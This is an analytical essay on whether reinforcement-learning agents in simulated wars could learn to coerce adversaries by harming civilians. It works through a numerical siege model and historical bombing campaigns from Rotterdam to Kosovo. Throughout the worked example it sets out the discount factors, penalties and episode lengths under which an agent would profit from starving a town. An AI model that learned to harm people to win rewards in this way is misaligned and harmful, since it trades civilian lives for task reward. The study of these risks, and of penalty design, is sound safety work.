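# Delayed credit assignment and discounting as barriers to learning coercion

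## Coercion as a problem of learning from delayed reward

Coercion means harming someone, or threatening to, so that an adversary changes its behaviour. An artificial agent that learns by reinforcement, repeating actions that have led to reward, might learn to coerce without anyone programming it to, if coercion leads to reward. The obstacle is that this reward usually comes late. For example, an agent in a simulated war might command the forces around a town. It can cut off the town's supplies, but it receives a reward only if the opposing force that holds the town later withdraws. It receives nothing when the roads close or while the food runs down, and if the withdrawal comes at all, it comes many decisions after the one that began the shortage.

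The garrison's withdrawal is the concession, meaning the change in the adversary's behaviour that the coercer wants. The coercive payoff is the reward the coercer gets from a concession that would not have come without the harm or threat. The agent gets the same reward if the garrison leaves because its headquarters recalled it, but none of that reward is coercive payoff. Whether such an agent would learn to starve towns depends on how far back it can trace a reward and how much it values a reward that comes so late. Few experiments train agents that can harm civilians to win concessions, so most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as pricing algorithms that punish rivals and programs that extort in repeated games.

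### Brute force, compellence and denial

An army could also take the town by storm. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling called this brute force and distinguished it from coercion, which means making the other side hand over what you want. Storming the town requires only that the garrison lose, while starving it works only if the garrison's commander, or the government behind him, decides to surrender. The physical acts may be identical. In Schelling's example, soldiers who hunted down the Comanches to exterminate them were using brute force, and soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the tribe behave were using coercion, though the suffering might have looked much the same.

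Schelling observed that inflicting pain gains nothing directly. It works through what people do to avoid it, so it works only if they know what would make it stop and believe that it would then stop. An agent that kept starving a town after its garrison had agreed to leave would give the next garrison no reason to agree.

Threats also differ in what they ask for. Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from starting something. For threats meant to make it do something, Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, proposed the word compellence, and the difference he drew is largely one of timing. A deterrer lays the minefield and waits, ideally for ever. A compeller usually has to begin the punishment and keep it up until the other side acts, so that "The payoff comes at the end". Blockade is his standard illustration. Cutting off supplies does little on the first day and not much more on the second,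 and nobody dies of its initial effects. Even when the pressure bites, a government may be unable to yield until power has shifted between its own factions, which adds another wait. (The vocabulary slips easily: *Coercion Theory* (2020) reports that a draft of an American joint doctrine publication used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.)

In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape uses "coercion" to mean only compellence and defines it as an effort to change a state's behaviour by manipulating costs and benefits. This usage suits a learning problem because successful compellence produces an event at a definite step, such as a withdrawal, whereas successful deterrence can be observed only as the continued absence of an action.

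Pape divides coercion by mechanism into punishment, which raises the costs or risks to the adversary's population, and denial, which persuades the adversary that its military plan will fail. Blockading the town to keep food from the inhabitants until their government gives way is punishment, and blockading it to keep ammunition from the garrison until it can no longer hold is denial. One closed road can do both, and Schelling remarked that it was never quite clear which purpose the naval blockades of the world wars served. In both cases the reward comes only when the adversary concedes, and Pape grants in *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of his theory, that even successful coercion usually takes nearly as long as fighting to a finish. Denial does produce earlier results that a designer might reward, such as wrecked trucks and empty magazines. A designer is much less likely to reward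 civilian hunger, so an agent would probably have to learn punishment from the concession alone.

### Harm for a concession and harm from indifference

Civilians can also starve because the agent's reward doesn't depend on what happens to them. Suppose the agent earns points as soon as it destroys a bridge, and the town's food happens to cross the same bridges. The agent can then starve the townspeople as a by-product, without having to learn anything about them.

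Harming people to win a concession is a different thing to learn, because the concession depends on their suffering. Schelling's account of the siege of Vera Cruz in 1847 illustrates the difference. After forty-eight hours of shellfire, the foreign consuls asked the American general, Winfield Scott, for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused, counting on the pressure inside the city to help bring about its surrender. A besieger indifferent to their suffering would have had no reason to keep them there. Designers can test for this by removing the civilians from the simulated town, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether closing the roads still increases the agent's reward. If it does, the agent had some other reason for closing them.

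Harm done to win a concession is harder to learn than harm done out of indifference, because only the first needs credit from a later event. But an agent can discover coercion through harm it already causes for other reasons. An agent that cuts roads to earn bridge points will sometimes see a garrison withdraw because the town is starving, and the reward for that withdrawal will further reinforce the road-cutting.

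The agent does not have to intend any of this. Pape defines coercion by the target's decision, regardless of the coercer's plans. In the Second World War the Allies expected no surrender short of decisive victory, but Italy surrendered in September 1943, when they held only a tiny part of its mainland, and Pape counts that as coercion. By this standard, a learner can coerce without any concept of its adversary's mind, as long as withdrawals follow shortages and training reinforces the behavior that caused the shortages.

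### How a reinforcement learner values the future

In their standard introductory textbook, Sutton and Barto describe reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward, with no teacher to name the right action. They identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as its two distinguishing features, and learning coercion is difficult in both respects.

At each step the agent observes its situation, or part of it, acts, and receives a reward, which may be zero. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to reset, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from the present step is

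r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value. The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its present policy.

The usual rule of thumb is that an agent with discount factor γ looks ahead about 1/(1−γ) steps, its effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a more exact definition, the number of steps after which all later steps together carry no more than a small fraction ε of the total weight. This number is log ε / log γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the weight still lies beyond step 100, and it takes 299 steps for the remainder to fall below 5 per cent. A reward past the effective horizon therefore counts for little, but a large enough concession there can still affect what the agent does now.

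The agent also has to estimate values from experience, and there are two basic ways to do it. A Monte Carlo method waits for the episode to finish, then moves its estimate for each step towards the total discounted reward that followed. After each step, a temporal-difference method adds the reward just received to γ times its current estimate for the next situation, and moves the previous estimate towards that sum. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. The temporal-difference target is available at every step, whereas the Monte Carlo target requires the entire episode (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

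Suppose a besieging agent's estimates all start at zero and the garrison withdraws for the first time after a long blockade. Monte Carlo learning raises the estimate for every step of that run, including the closing of the roads and everything irrelevant that the agent did in the meantime. One-step temporal-difference learning, in its simplest form, raises only the estimate for the last situation before the withdrawal. Each further success carries the increase one step back, so the increase may need about as many successes to reach the closing of the roads as there are steps between that and the withdrawal. Temporal-difference learning bases its estimates on other estimates that may be wrong, which biases them. Monte Carlo learning uses whole-episode returns, which are noisy. *TD or not TD* (2018) points out that this noise grows with long horizons and large discount factors, the same conditions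 that make a distant concession worth having.

### Four barriers

Four things can keep the agent at the siege from learning to coerce.

Discounting may make coercion a losing choice under the training objective. A blockade reduces reward at every step through fuel use, losses and any penalty the designers attach to civilian deaths. These reductions begin immediately and at nearly full weight, while the reward for a concession t steps later is multiplied by γ^t. If the discounted total is negative, a learner that optimises the training objective perfectly will leave the roads open, even where the undiscounted total would favour closing them.

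An episode may end before the garrison gives in. Rewards after the reset don't count towards that episode's return, so a garrison that would have left one step later is worth no more to the agent than one that would never have left. This barrier can exist even when there is almost no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that designers of finite-horizon tasks may set the discount factor at or near 1 to keep the agent focused on the goal. *TD or not TD* describes discounting and summing rewards over a fixed number of steps as the two typical ways to limit a return, so most training set-ups will have some form of one barrier or the other.

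The agent may never try the full harmful sequence while exploring. A blockade has to hold until the other side yields, but early in training the agent acts more or less at random and will soon let a convoy through. The probability of an unbroken blockade shrinks exponentially with the number of steps it must last. If each step also carries a penalty, the agent will learn to avoid blockades long before it has held one long enough to see a garrison leave.

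**Credit assignment.** The agent may receive the payoff but fail to learn what caused it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines this problem as learning, from finite experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. The survey distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse: delayed reward, where actions may regularly cause outcomes but only after some time, and sparse reward, where most actions don't affect the outcome and the agent rarely gets a signal to learn from. The reward in the siege is both delayed and sparse.

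Delay takes two forms in their account, and a besieger can face either. Sometimes an early action earns a reward only if the right actions follow it, as when an agent must pick up a key before it can open a door. A cordon works this way, since it fails if the agent abandons it. In other cases the later decisions hardly matter, and the agent must learn to ignore them. Poisoning the town's only well would be an example, because that one act determines the outcome but a long stretch of irrelevant activity separates it from the surrender. Most methods handle this badly because they treat closeness in time as a sign of causation. If the agent happened to be moving a patrol when the garrison left, they credit the patrol with the surrender.

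Pignatelli and colleagues also distinguish failures of exploration from failures of credit assignment. Exploration has to produce the first successes and keep producing them. Once the agent has experienced enough successes, a continued failure to learn is a failure of credit assignment. They consider it an open question how many successes are enough, and cite several studies in which widely used algorithms could learn little from a few isolated ones. An agent could therefore starve a town into surrender once or twice by accident during training without learning to do it again.

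The same problem arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, describes agents that act for ten to more than a hundred turns and receive a single reward at the end, so a wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that training then reinforces idle actions that happened to occur in successful runs and suppresses useful ones that occurred in failed runs. Training would therefore suppress a sound blockade if the run ended shortly before it worked.

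Coercion adds a complication because the concession depends on someone else's decision. Zhang lists this difficulty as agent coupling, meaning that one agent's action changes the path of another agent's policy. Of the 42 methods in the survey that were audited in full text, seven explicitly address it. Zhang also shows that when the record of actions and outcomes omits something relevant, such as a recall order from the garrison's headquarters, it may be impossible to tell from the record even whether an action helped or hurt. The clean remedy is to restore the same state and run it forward again with a different action, which is sometimes possible in a simulator but not in a war.

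Discounting and the end of the episode determine which policy is optimal under the training objective, while exploration and credit assignment determine which policies an agent can find with limited data. More training can reduce the exploration and credit assignment problems, but it does not change which policy is optimal. If discounting or the end of the episode makes coercion suboptimal, more training only brings the agent closer to a policy that leaves the town alone. A designer who raises the discount factor or lengthens the episode may make coercion the best policy available, but the longer gap between the closed road and the withdrawal makes that policy harder to discover.

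## A worked example of a siege

The numbers in this siege are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. At each of the first ten steps of an episode, the agent can turn back a food convoy bound for the town, and each convoy it turns back reduces its reward by 1. If it turns back all ten, the probability that the garrison will withdraw rises by p = 0.5. Turning back fewer does not change the probability. If the garrison withdraws, it does so at step 200, and the agent receives a reward of 100.

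The model is simpler than any real siege because the garrison never adapts and always takes the same time to give in. Ten attacks on the garrison's own trenches, with the same penalty and the same p, would also produce the same sums as ten attacks on civilians. The agent would treat civilians differently only if its designers set a larger penalty for harming them.

### When coercion pays

A reward at step 200 counts γ^200 times its face value, and the blockade adds p to the chance of getting it, so the blockade raises the expected return by γ^200 · p · 100. Against this stand the ten costs, the first at full weight and the tenth at γ^9. They add up to 1 + γ + … + γ^9, which equals (1 − γ^10)/(1 − γ). Coercion therefore beats restraint when

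γ^200 · p · 100 > (1 − γ^10)/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Expected gain from the concession | Cost of the ten acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 0.992 | 125 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 18.3 | 9.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 40.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | unlimited | 50 | 10 |

Raising γ hardly changes the agent's loss, which comes at the start, but greatly increases its gain. The net value of coercion is about −2.9 at γ = 0.99 and about 31 at γ = 0.999. The loss and gain are equal at γ ≈ 0.9918, where the effective horizon is about 122 steps. A designer who relied on the rule of thumb would wrongly think a concession 200 steps away was safely out of reach.

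A discount factor of γ = 0.99 is not safe in itself either. Coercion would still be worthwhile if the garrison gave in by step 164, or if its withdrawal were worth 143 instead of 100. At γ = 0.999, the agent would wait about 1,600 steps for the garrison to give in.

Since the costs are almost undiscounted, the break-even discount factor is close to (10/50)^(1/200), the ratio of cost to expected prize raised to the power of one over the delay. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, derives a threshold of the same form. His agent can stay where it is for a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. It stays whenever ε > γ^H. He calls a discount factor "myopic" if it is too low to yield the policy that a sufficiently far-sighted agent would choose, and he shows that the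 range of values that are not myopic shrinks towards nothing as H grows. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly proves that once γ passes a threshold, a policy that always succeeds is sure to beat one that succeeds only some of the time. Denis treats myopia as a design failure, but here it would benefit the people in the town, because a myopic agent would not find the siege worthwhile.

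The break-even value applies to an agent at step 0, with all ten convoys still to come. Once a siege is under way, the losses already taken no longer count. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has turned back three convoys, perhaps through random exploration or because it was earning points for something else, faces a remaining loss of about 6.8 and an expected gain of about 6.9, so its best course is to finish. Discounting at this level therefore keeps an agent from choosing to start a siege but not from completing one it has already begun.

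### Harm that costs the agent nothing

If turning back a convoy carries no penalty for the agent, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. The left-hand side is positive for every γ above zero, so coercion increases the agent's discounted return, and a perfect optimiser with no better use for those ten steps would starve the town. At γ = 0.9, however, the prospect of a withdrawal is worth only about 0.00000004 at the outset. Ordinary estimation error would be much larger than that, and any other use of the ten steps would be worth more.

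Discounting shrinks the incentive to coerce but cannot reverse it by itself, which limits how far it can protect anyone. The reversal at 0.992 happened only because the discounted gain fell below an immediate penalty. In a simulator whose reward gives no weight to civilians, that penalty would have to come from fuel use, losses or missed opportunities, and these may not be large enough.

Adding a penalty for harm can deter the agent. In this model, the penalty per convoy must be just over 0.70 at γ = 0.99 and just over 4.1 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, it must exceed 5, because the penalties for ten convoys then have to outweigh an expected gain of 50. A penalty above 5 therefore makes restraint the better policy at every discount factor, and the designers no longer need discounting to deter the agent. To set the penalty, however, they need to know what the concession is worth. If the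 concession were worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 50.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Designers might well attach the penalty to deaths instead of to convoys, and people starve some time after the food stops. Suppose each penalty of 1 arrives 100 steps after the convoy that caused it. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty falls from 9.6 to 3.5 while the expected gain stays at 6.7, so coercion again has a positive expected return.

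*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises violations differently, by reducing the weight of everything that comes after them. In its experiments, a violation of size c multiplies later rewards by exp(−kc), where k sets the severity, and the episode continues. If kc were 0.25 per convoy, ten convoys would cut the weight of the concession to about 8 per cent of its original value. Like discounting, this shrinks the gain but leaves it positive. If harm has no other penalty, the scheme deters only an agent that has other future rewards to lose.

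### An episode of 150 steps

Now suppose the designers reset the simulation at step 150. The withdrawal at step 200 never enters the return, so the blockade costs about 10 and earns nothing, whether γ is 0.99, 0.999 or 1. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the objective of an agent trained for a fixed period does not go beyond the time limit, so even a perfectly patient one would have no interest in step 200. (Some training methods estimate what would have followed the cut-off, which brings the concession back into view.)

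The short episode only removes the incentive to coerce. If harm carries no penalty, an agent with a 150-step episode gets the same return whether it feeds the town or starves it, so training will not favor either.

### Stumbling on a blockade

At γ = 0.999, with a long enough episode, coercion is the best policy, but the agent still has to find it. If it chooses at random among five actions at each step, one of which turns back the convoy, it will choose that action ten times in a row about once in 5^10, or 9.8 million, episodes. Only half of those blockades produce a withdrawal, so the first withdrawal takes about 20 million episodes on average (assuming the garrison never leaves otherwise).

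That wait is long but not impossible. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues note in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) that developers routinely train algorithms in simulation for millions to trillions of episodes. But a siege of twenty convoys would need 95 trillion episodes for a single complete blockade. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the classical version of this problem, the combination lock, in which one wrong action ends the attempt and only the last step is rewarded. An agent acting at random learns nothing about the right sequence until it happens to complete it.

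The siege is harder to learn than a plain lock because each correct step also brings a penalty, which teaches the agent to avoid blockades. Osband and colleagues built an example with this feature, in which a boat crosses an N-by-N grid in N steps. To reach a chest in the far corner, it has to go right every time, with a small penalty per move. The chest holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth -1, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that always does what currently looks best never finds out. An agent that adds random deviations, the most common way to explore, needs on the order of 2^N episodes, which is more than a quadrillion for N = 50.

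An optimistic agent, which assumes that the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise, solves the same problem within N episodes. So the exploration barrier depends heavily on how the agent explores. An optimistic besieger would try a full blockade early because it had never seen how one ends. The boat's problem is unusually easy for an optimistic agent, though, since the agent knows everything about the grid except which action moves it right and what is in the chest. A simulated war has many untried courses of action besides starving the town.

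*PC-PG* (2020) used two harsher locks, one with a reward of 5 at the end and the other with a reward of 2. Each correct step carried a penalty of 1/H, where H is the length of the lock, and giving up carried none. A standard algorithm with a bonus for novelty reached the end of a lock despite the penalties, but it settled on the better lock only about half the time. If a besieger could either starve a garrison out or negotiate its surrender, an agent of this kind might keep to whichever method it happened to complete first.

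### From the withdrawal back to the first convoy

Once a blockade has worked, the agent has to connect the withdrawal with convoys it turned back about 200 steps earlier. One-step temporal-difference learning moves the information back only one step per success. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that if all estimates start at zero, the first update for an action i steps before the reward is α^(i+1) times the reward. The learning rate α is the fraction of the way that each update moves an estimate towards its target. For the first convoy, i is 200, so with α = 0.1 and a reward of 100, the first update is 10^-199.

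Later updates add to the estimate for the first convoy. If the agent ran an identical blockade every time, that estimate would reach half its final value after about 2,000 episodes, roughly the delay divided by the learning rate. Real agents vary their actions, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the number of updates needed then grows exponentially with the delay. The exploration problem multiplies the number of episodes required. An agent that acts at random completes a blockade once in 9.8 million episodes, so it would need nearly 1.9 billion episodes before one-step updates reached even the tenth convoy.

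Few designers would use such a learner for a task like this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual remedy, an eligibility trace, which lets one reward update many earlier steps at once. Each step back multiplies the trace by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 (one-step learning) and 1 (in effect, Monte Carlo). At γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, about 0.003 per cent of an update reaches the first convoy, 200 steps back. At λ = 0.99, 11 per cent does. People seem to have something like a trace too. *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making* (2017) found behavioural and physiological signs that a single reward reinforces choices more than one step before it.

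*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) uses the term "credit assignment length" for a common measure of the difficulty. It equals the length of the episode if the only reward comes at the final step. The siege has a credit assignment length of about 200 steps. Zhang reports that researchers have evaluated credit assignment methods for language-model agents on runs of 5 to 30 turns.

### How many sieges it takes to tell

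Even an agent with many completed blockades behind it has to tell their effect from chance. Let Δ be the true difference in average return between coercion and restraint, and σ the standard deviation of the return from one episode to the next. If the agent averages n episodes of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Requiring Δ to be at least two standard errors gives

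n = 8σ²/Δ²

At γ = 0.999, Δ is about 30.98. The agent needs 21 episodes of each kind if σ = 50 and 2,085 if σ = 500. The withdrawal has a 50% chance of happening and is worth about 82 discounted points, which alone gives a standard deviation of 41, so σ = 50 is realistic only if little else affects the return. An agent that also wins and loses battles elsewhere during those 200 steps would need closer to 2,085.

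These estimates are lenient, because a test with a threshold of two standard errors detects a true difference of exactly that size only half the time. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the general formula for comparing two groups. At the conventional 80 per cent chance of detection, it roughly doubles the numbers, to 41 and 4,090. A reinforcement learner runs no significance test and can drift in the right direction on weaker evidence, but it can also drift in the wrong one. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, describe a case in which ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five, looked like runs of two different algorithms. After a handful of sieges, an agent could similarly credit a blockade that had achieved nothing.

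The number of episodes needed also rises sharply near break-even. At γ = 0.992 coercion is better by only 0.38, and with σ still at 50 the agent would need more than 130,000 episodes of each policy to detect the difference. Denis makes the corresponding theoretical point that when two policies are this close in value, an algorithm that guarantees a nearly optimal result may return either.

Suppose instead that the blockade is not all-or-nothing, and each convoy turned back adds 0.05 to the probability of withdrawal, whatever happens to the rest. A random agent turns back two convoys in ten on average, so it gets evidence about the effect of hunger from the beginning, without needing a lucky sequence. But a single convoy changes the probability by only a tenth as much as the full blockade did. Because the formula squares Δ, learning the effect of one convoy takes a hundred times as many episodes,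 or 2,085 of each kind even in the quiet war.

### Withdrawals that would have happened anyway

The formula requires episodes of restraint as well as coercion because p is the increase in the probability of withdrawal caused by the blockade. Suppose the garrison would withdraw with probability q if the agent let every convoy through. Restraint then earns γ^200 · q · 100, and the blockade earns γ^200 · (q + p) · 100 minus its cost. The difference between them is γ^200 · p · 100 minus that cost, which doesn't depend on q.

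Using the raw success rate instead can give badly wrong answers. Say the garrison leaves in 90 per cent of blockades and would leave in 85 per cent of episodes anyway. At γ = 0.999 the blockade appears to bring in about 74 for a cost of 10, but its real contribution is about 4, so it loses the agent 6. An agent that has tried both policies often enough will value the blockade at about 64 and restraint at about 70, and will leave the roads open. If it has only ever blockaded, it has an estimate of 64 for starving the town and, for feeding it, whatever number its designers started it with. (p can also be negative, if hunger hardens the garrison, and then no discount factor makes the blockade worthwhile.)

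Many algorithms build in a comparison of this sort. They score an action by its advantage, which Pignatelli and colleagues define as the action's expected return minus the average return from the same situation under the present policy. But that average depends on the agent's own habits. If an agent always blockades, the average is the value of blockading, so blockading again has an advantage of zero. The survey also describes a counterfactual version, which tries to separate the action's contribution from luck outside the agent's control, such as a recall order from the garrison's headquarters.

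Harm may also only hasten a withdrawal that would have happened anyway. Suppose the garrison is certain to leave at step 400 if the agent lets the convoys through, and at step 200 if it starves the town. The blockade then gains only the earlier date, which is worth 100 · (γ^200 − γ^400). Without discounting, this gain is zero, so the agent has no reason to accept a loss of 10 for it. At γ = 0.99, the gain is about 11.6 and the loss is 9.6, so the agent starves the town to get the reward sooner. In this version, coercion yields a higher return only for discount factors between about 0.989 and 0.9994.

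*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that a policy can be optimal at a low discount factor, stop being optimal at a higher one, and become optimal again nearer to 1. Lowering γ from 0.9999 to 0.99 would make the original siege unprofitable and this one profitable.

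## How soon and how often bombing civilians wins concessions

The probability and timing of a withdrawal were assumptions in the siege model. Real governments have conceded within hours of a bombing, after months of it, or not at all. Air campaigns are good evidence on how likely and how slow concessions are, because they have known dates and fairly clear demands, and involve real non-combatants.

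### Rotterdam, Rolling Thunder and Kosovo

Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940. On the morning of 14 May, according to Pape, the Dutch received an ultimatum to stop resisting or German aircraft would destroy Rotterdam and Utrecht, and then other towns. At least fifty bombers attacked Rotterdam, and the country surrendered that day with its main formations intact, so an agent would have received its reward almost immediately. (Pape dates the raid to 13 May, but the usual date is the 14th.) But the Dutch were already losing. They had planned to blow up the bridges across the Rhine, but German paratroopers prevented them from destroying several key ones before heavy ground forces arrived. Britain could not send enough help to change the outcome, so the raid may have gained Germany only a few days.

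Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, lasted from 2 March 1965 to 31 October 1968. The United States demanded that Hanoi stop sending men and supplies into South Vietnam and negotiate a peace, but 1,339 days of bombing won no significant concession. The two governments reached an "understanding" in May 1968, but Pape doesn't count it, because Hanoi would not confirm it publicly and began violating it at once. Pape argues that the campaign failed because guerrillas in the South needed so few supplies that bombing the North could barely hamper them. Poor execution doesn't explain the failure well, because the Americans tried several strategies. They first threatened North Vietnam's industry by gradually escalating the bombing, then attacked its supply routes, and in 1967 destroyed most of the industry within months.

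By 1972 Hanoi had switched to a conventional invasion, which did depend on supplies. A new bombing campaign, Linebacker I, ran from 10 May to 23 October and led Hanoi to halt the offensive and accept American terms. When the agreement stalled, eleven more days of bombing in December revived it. Pape points out in his later article that the 1972 raids killed fewer civilians than Rolling Thunder had. If an agent treated the whole war as one episode, a Monte Carlo update would credit the early years of bombing, as well as the late raids, for the concession.

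NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 10 June 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo and admit an international force. He accepted on 3 June, 71 days after the bombing began. Pape calls this the one case in a century in which punishing civilians may have had a coercive effect. The bombs killed about 500 Serb civilians and damaged the economy, but Pape thinks Milosevic was more afraid of an invasion. NATO had put over 35,000 combat troops on Kosovo's borders and widened the supply roads in Albania, while its attacks on new strategic targets were falling off sharply. Pape also quotes the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin on NATO's plan for a ground operation. But Chernomyrdin was speaking on 8 June, five days after Milosevic accepted, so the remark is weak evidence of what changed Milosevic's mind.

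### How often it works

In both Rotterdam and Kosovo, the bombing of a country's cities coincided with a military threat, and no single case can separate their effects. Pape tried to separate them using 33 strategic air campaigns from 1917 to 1991, which he divided into 40 cases because conditions sometimes changed partway through. He rated a target's civilian vulnerability as high if at least 1 per cent of the population might die despite the best precautions, and its military vulnerability as high if even extra military effort could not assure control of the disputed territory. He counted coercion as successful if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

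Four of the 40 cases involved nuclear threats, and all four succeeded. The other 36 divide as follows.

| Successes in conventional cases | Military vulnerability high | Military vulnerability medium or low |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vulnerability high | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Civilian vulnerability medium or low | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

Coercers succeeded in a third of the cases in each row, so greater danger to civilians made no difference overall. They never succeeded when the target could still hope to hold its ground. This pattern would make it harder for an agent to learn punishment with conventional weapons, though a simulator that allows unlimited destruction would be closer to the nuclear cases.

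The table makes the evidence look cleaner than it is. Pape developed his theory partly from Japan and Vietnam, which he also used to test it, and he rated leaders' expectations knowing how each campaign ended. According to War on the Rocks, later scholars often found his categories of strategic attack too mechanistic.

A second study nevertheless reached a similar result. Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, applied a multivariate probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to all attempts at air power coercion from 1917 to 1999. Success was more likely when the target's military was more vulnerable, and less likely when the demand was for a change of leadership. Civilian vulnerability and the target's type of regime had no effect. The study counted 19 successes in 53 cases, or 36 per cent, as quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Like any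 raw success rate, that figure includes targets that would have given in anyway.

Terrorist groups have done worse. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups had achieved only 7 per cent of their 42 policy objectives, and those that attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed. The Jerusalem Post lists the three successes: Hezbollah's expulsion of peacekeepers from Lebanon in 1984, its expulsion of Israeli forces in 1985 and 2000, and the Tamil Tigers' partial control of areas of Sri Lanka after 1990. Because the list covers groups that Washington still considered terrorists in 2001, it would tend to miss any that had already won and entered government. Weak groups may also attack civilians because they can't reach soldiers, in which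 case their weakness could explain both the choice of target and the failure.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places between 2000 and 2005. He paired each shelled village with a similar unshelled one, matching them on terrain, population, poverty, earlier rebel attacks and other factors, and compared rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Relative to the unshelled villages, attacks in the shelled ones fell by about 24 per cent, and Lyall found no sign that they had moved to neighbouring villages.

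Lyall's comparison depends on the shelling being close to random. Most of it was "harassment and interdiction" fire, for which gunners deliberately chose random times, and he attributes much of the rest to drunkenness and accidents. A writer at the blog Duck of Minerva doubted that such fire is truly random. Lyall also cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which indiscriminate violence provoked more resistance. He warns against extrapolating from 90 days to the outcome of a war.

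A drop in attacks also doesn't mean the rebels have surrendered. In Lyall's theory, heavy violence can wreck the rebels' logistics, which is closer to denial, while lighter violence can lead villagers to press the rebels to stop operating nearby, which is coercion through civilians. Unlike in the bombing campaigns, though, an agent that loses reward whenever rebels attack its troops would get evidence about shelling within weeks. It could learn to shell villages without ever seeing the war end.

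### Desperate coercers and unused threats

All these success rates depend on when people choose to harm civilians. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes finds that states are more likely to do so when a war is going badly, and that democracies are especially prone to it when desperate. His data set covers all interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2003, according to a Carnegie Council review. His earlier article, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, gives a second motive, the intention to annex territory. A state that attacks people to drive them off land isn't necessarily trying to win a concession.

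If states attack civilians mainly when they are losing, a low success rate partly reflects how bad their position already was, just as a treatment that doctors reserve for dying patients has a low survival rate. An exploring agent will starve towns in easy wars as well as desperate ones, so its success rate may be quite different from the historical one.

A list of actual bombings would also leave out threats that worked without violence. In 1937 a British government committee estimated that a German air offensive would kill 600,000 people in sixty days, and ministers still believed it during the Czech crisis of September 1938. Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give up the Sudetenland, its fortified border region, without a bomb falling on London or Paris. Pape includes this case as a success, though he also thinks it mattered that neither government saw any way to save Czechoslovakia.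 A similar threat over Poland failed the next year, contrary to his theory's prediction. An agent could learn to make such threats only if it had some way to signal them and an opponent that could anticipate the harm.

Pape's choice of cases probably makes concessions look rarer than they would be when the stakes are small. He left out British air policing in the Middle East, including the 1934 bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make their leaders pay a fine of 500 dollars and surrender some raiders. He reasoned that a target with little to lose by conceding may do so under hardly any pressure, and many simulated garrisons are in that position.

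### From days to decision steps

The number of steps between harm and concession depends on how often the agent acts. The table below uses the siege's break-even condition and its 10-to-50 ratio of loss to expected prize, so a concession t steps away is worth pursuing when γ^t exceeds 0.2. The delay for Rotterdam is rounded up to a day. The Rolling Thunder row shows the γ the agent would have needed if Hanoi had conceded on the last day.

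| Campaign | Delay | One decision a second | One an hour | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 1 day | 86,400 steps, γ = 0.99998 | 24 steps, γ = 0.935 | 1 step, γ = 0.2 |
| Kosovo | 71 days | 6.1 million steps, γ = 0.9999997 | 1,704 steps, γ = 0.9991 | 71 steps, γ = 0.978 |
| Linebacker I | 166 days | 14.3 million steps, γ = 0.9999999 | 3,984 steps, γ = 0.9996 | 166 steps, γ = 0.990 |
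| Rolling Thunder | None in 1,339 days | 116 million steps, γ = 0.99999999 | 32,136 steps, γ = 0.99995 | 1,339 steps, γ = 0.9988 |

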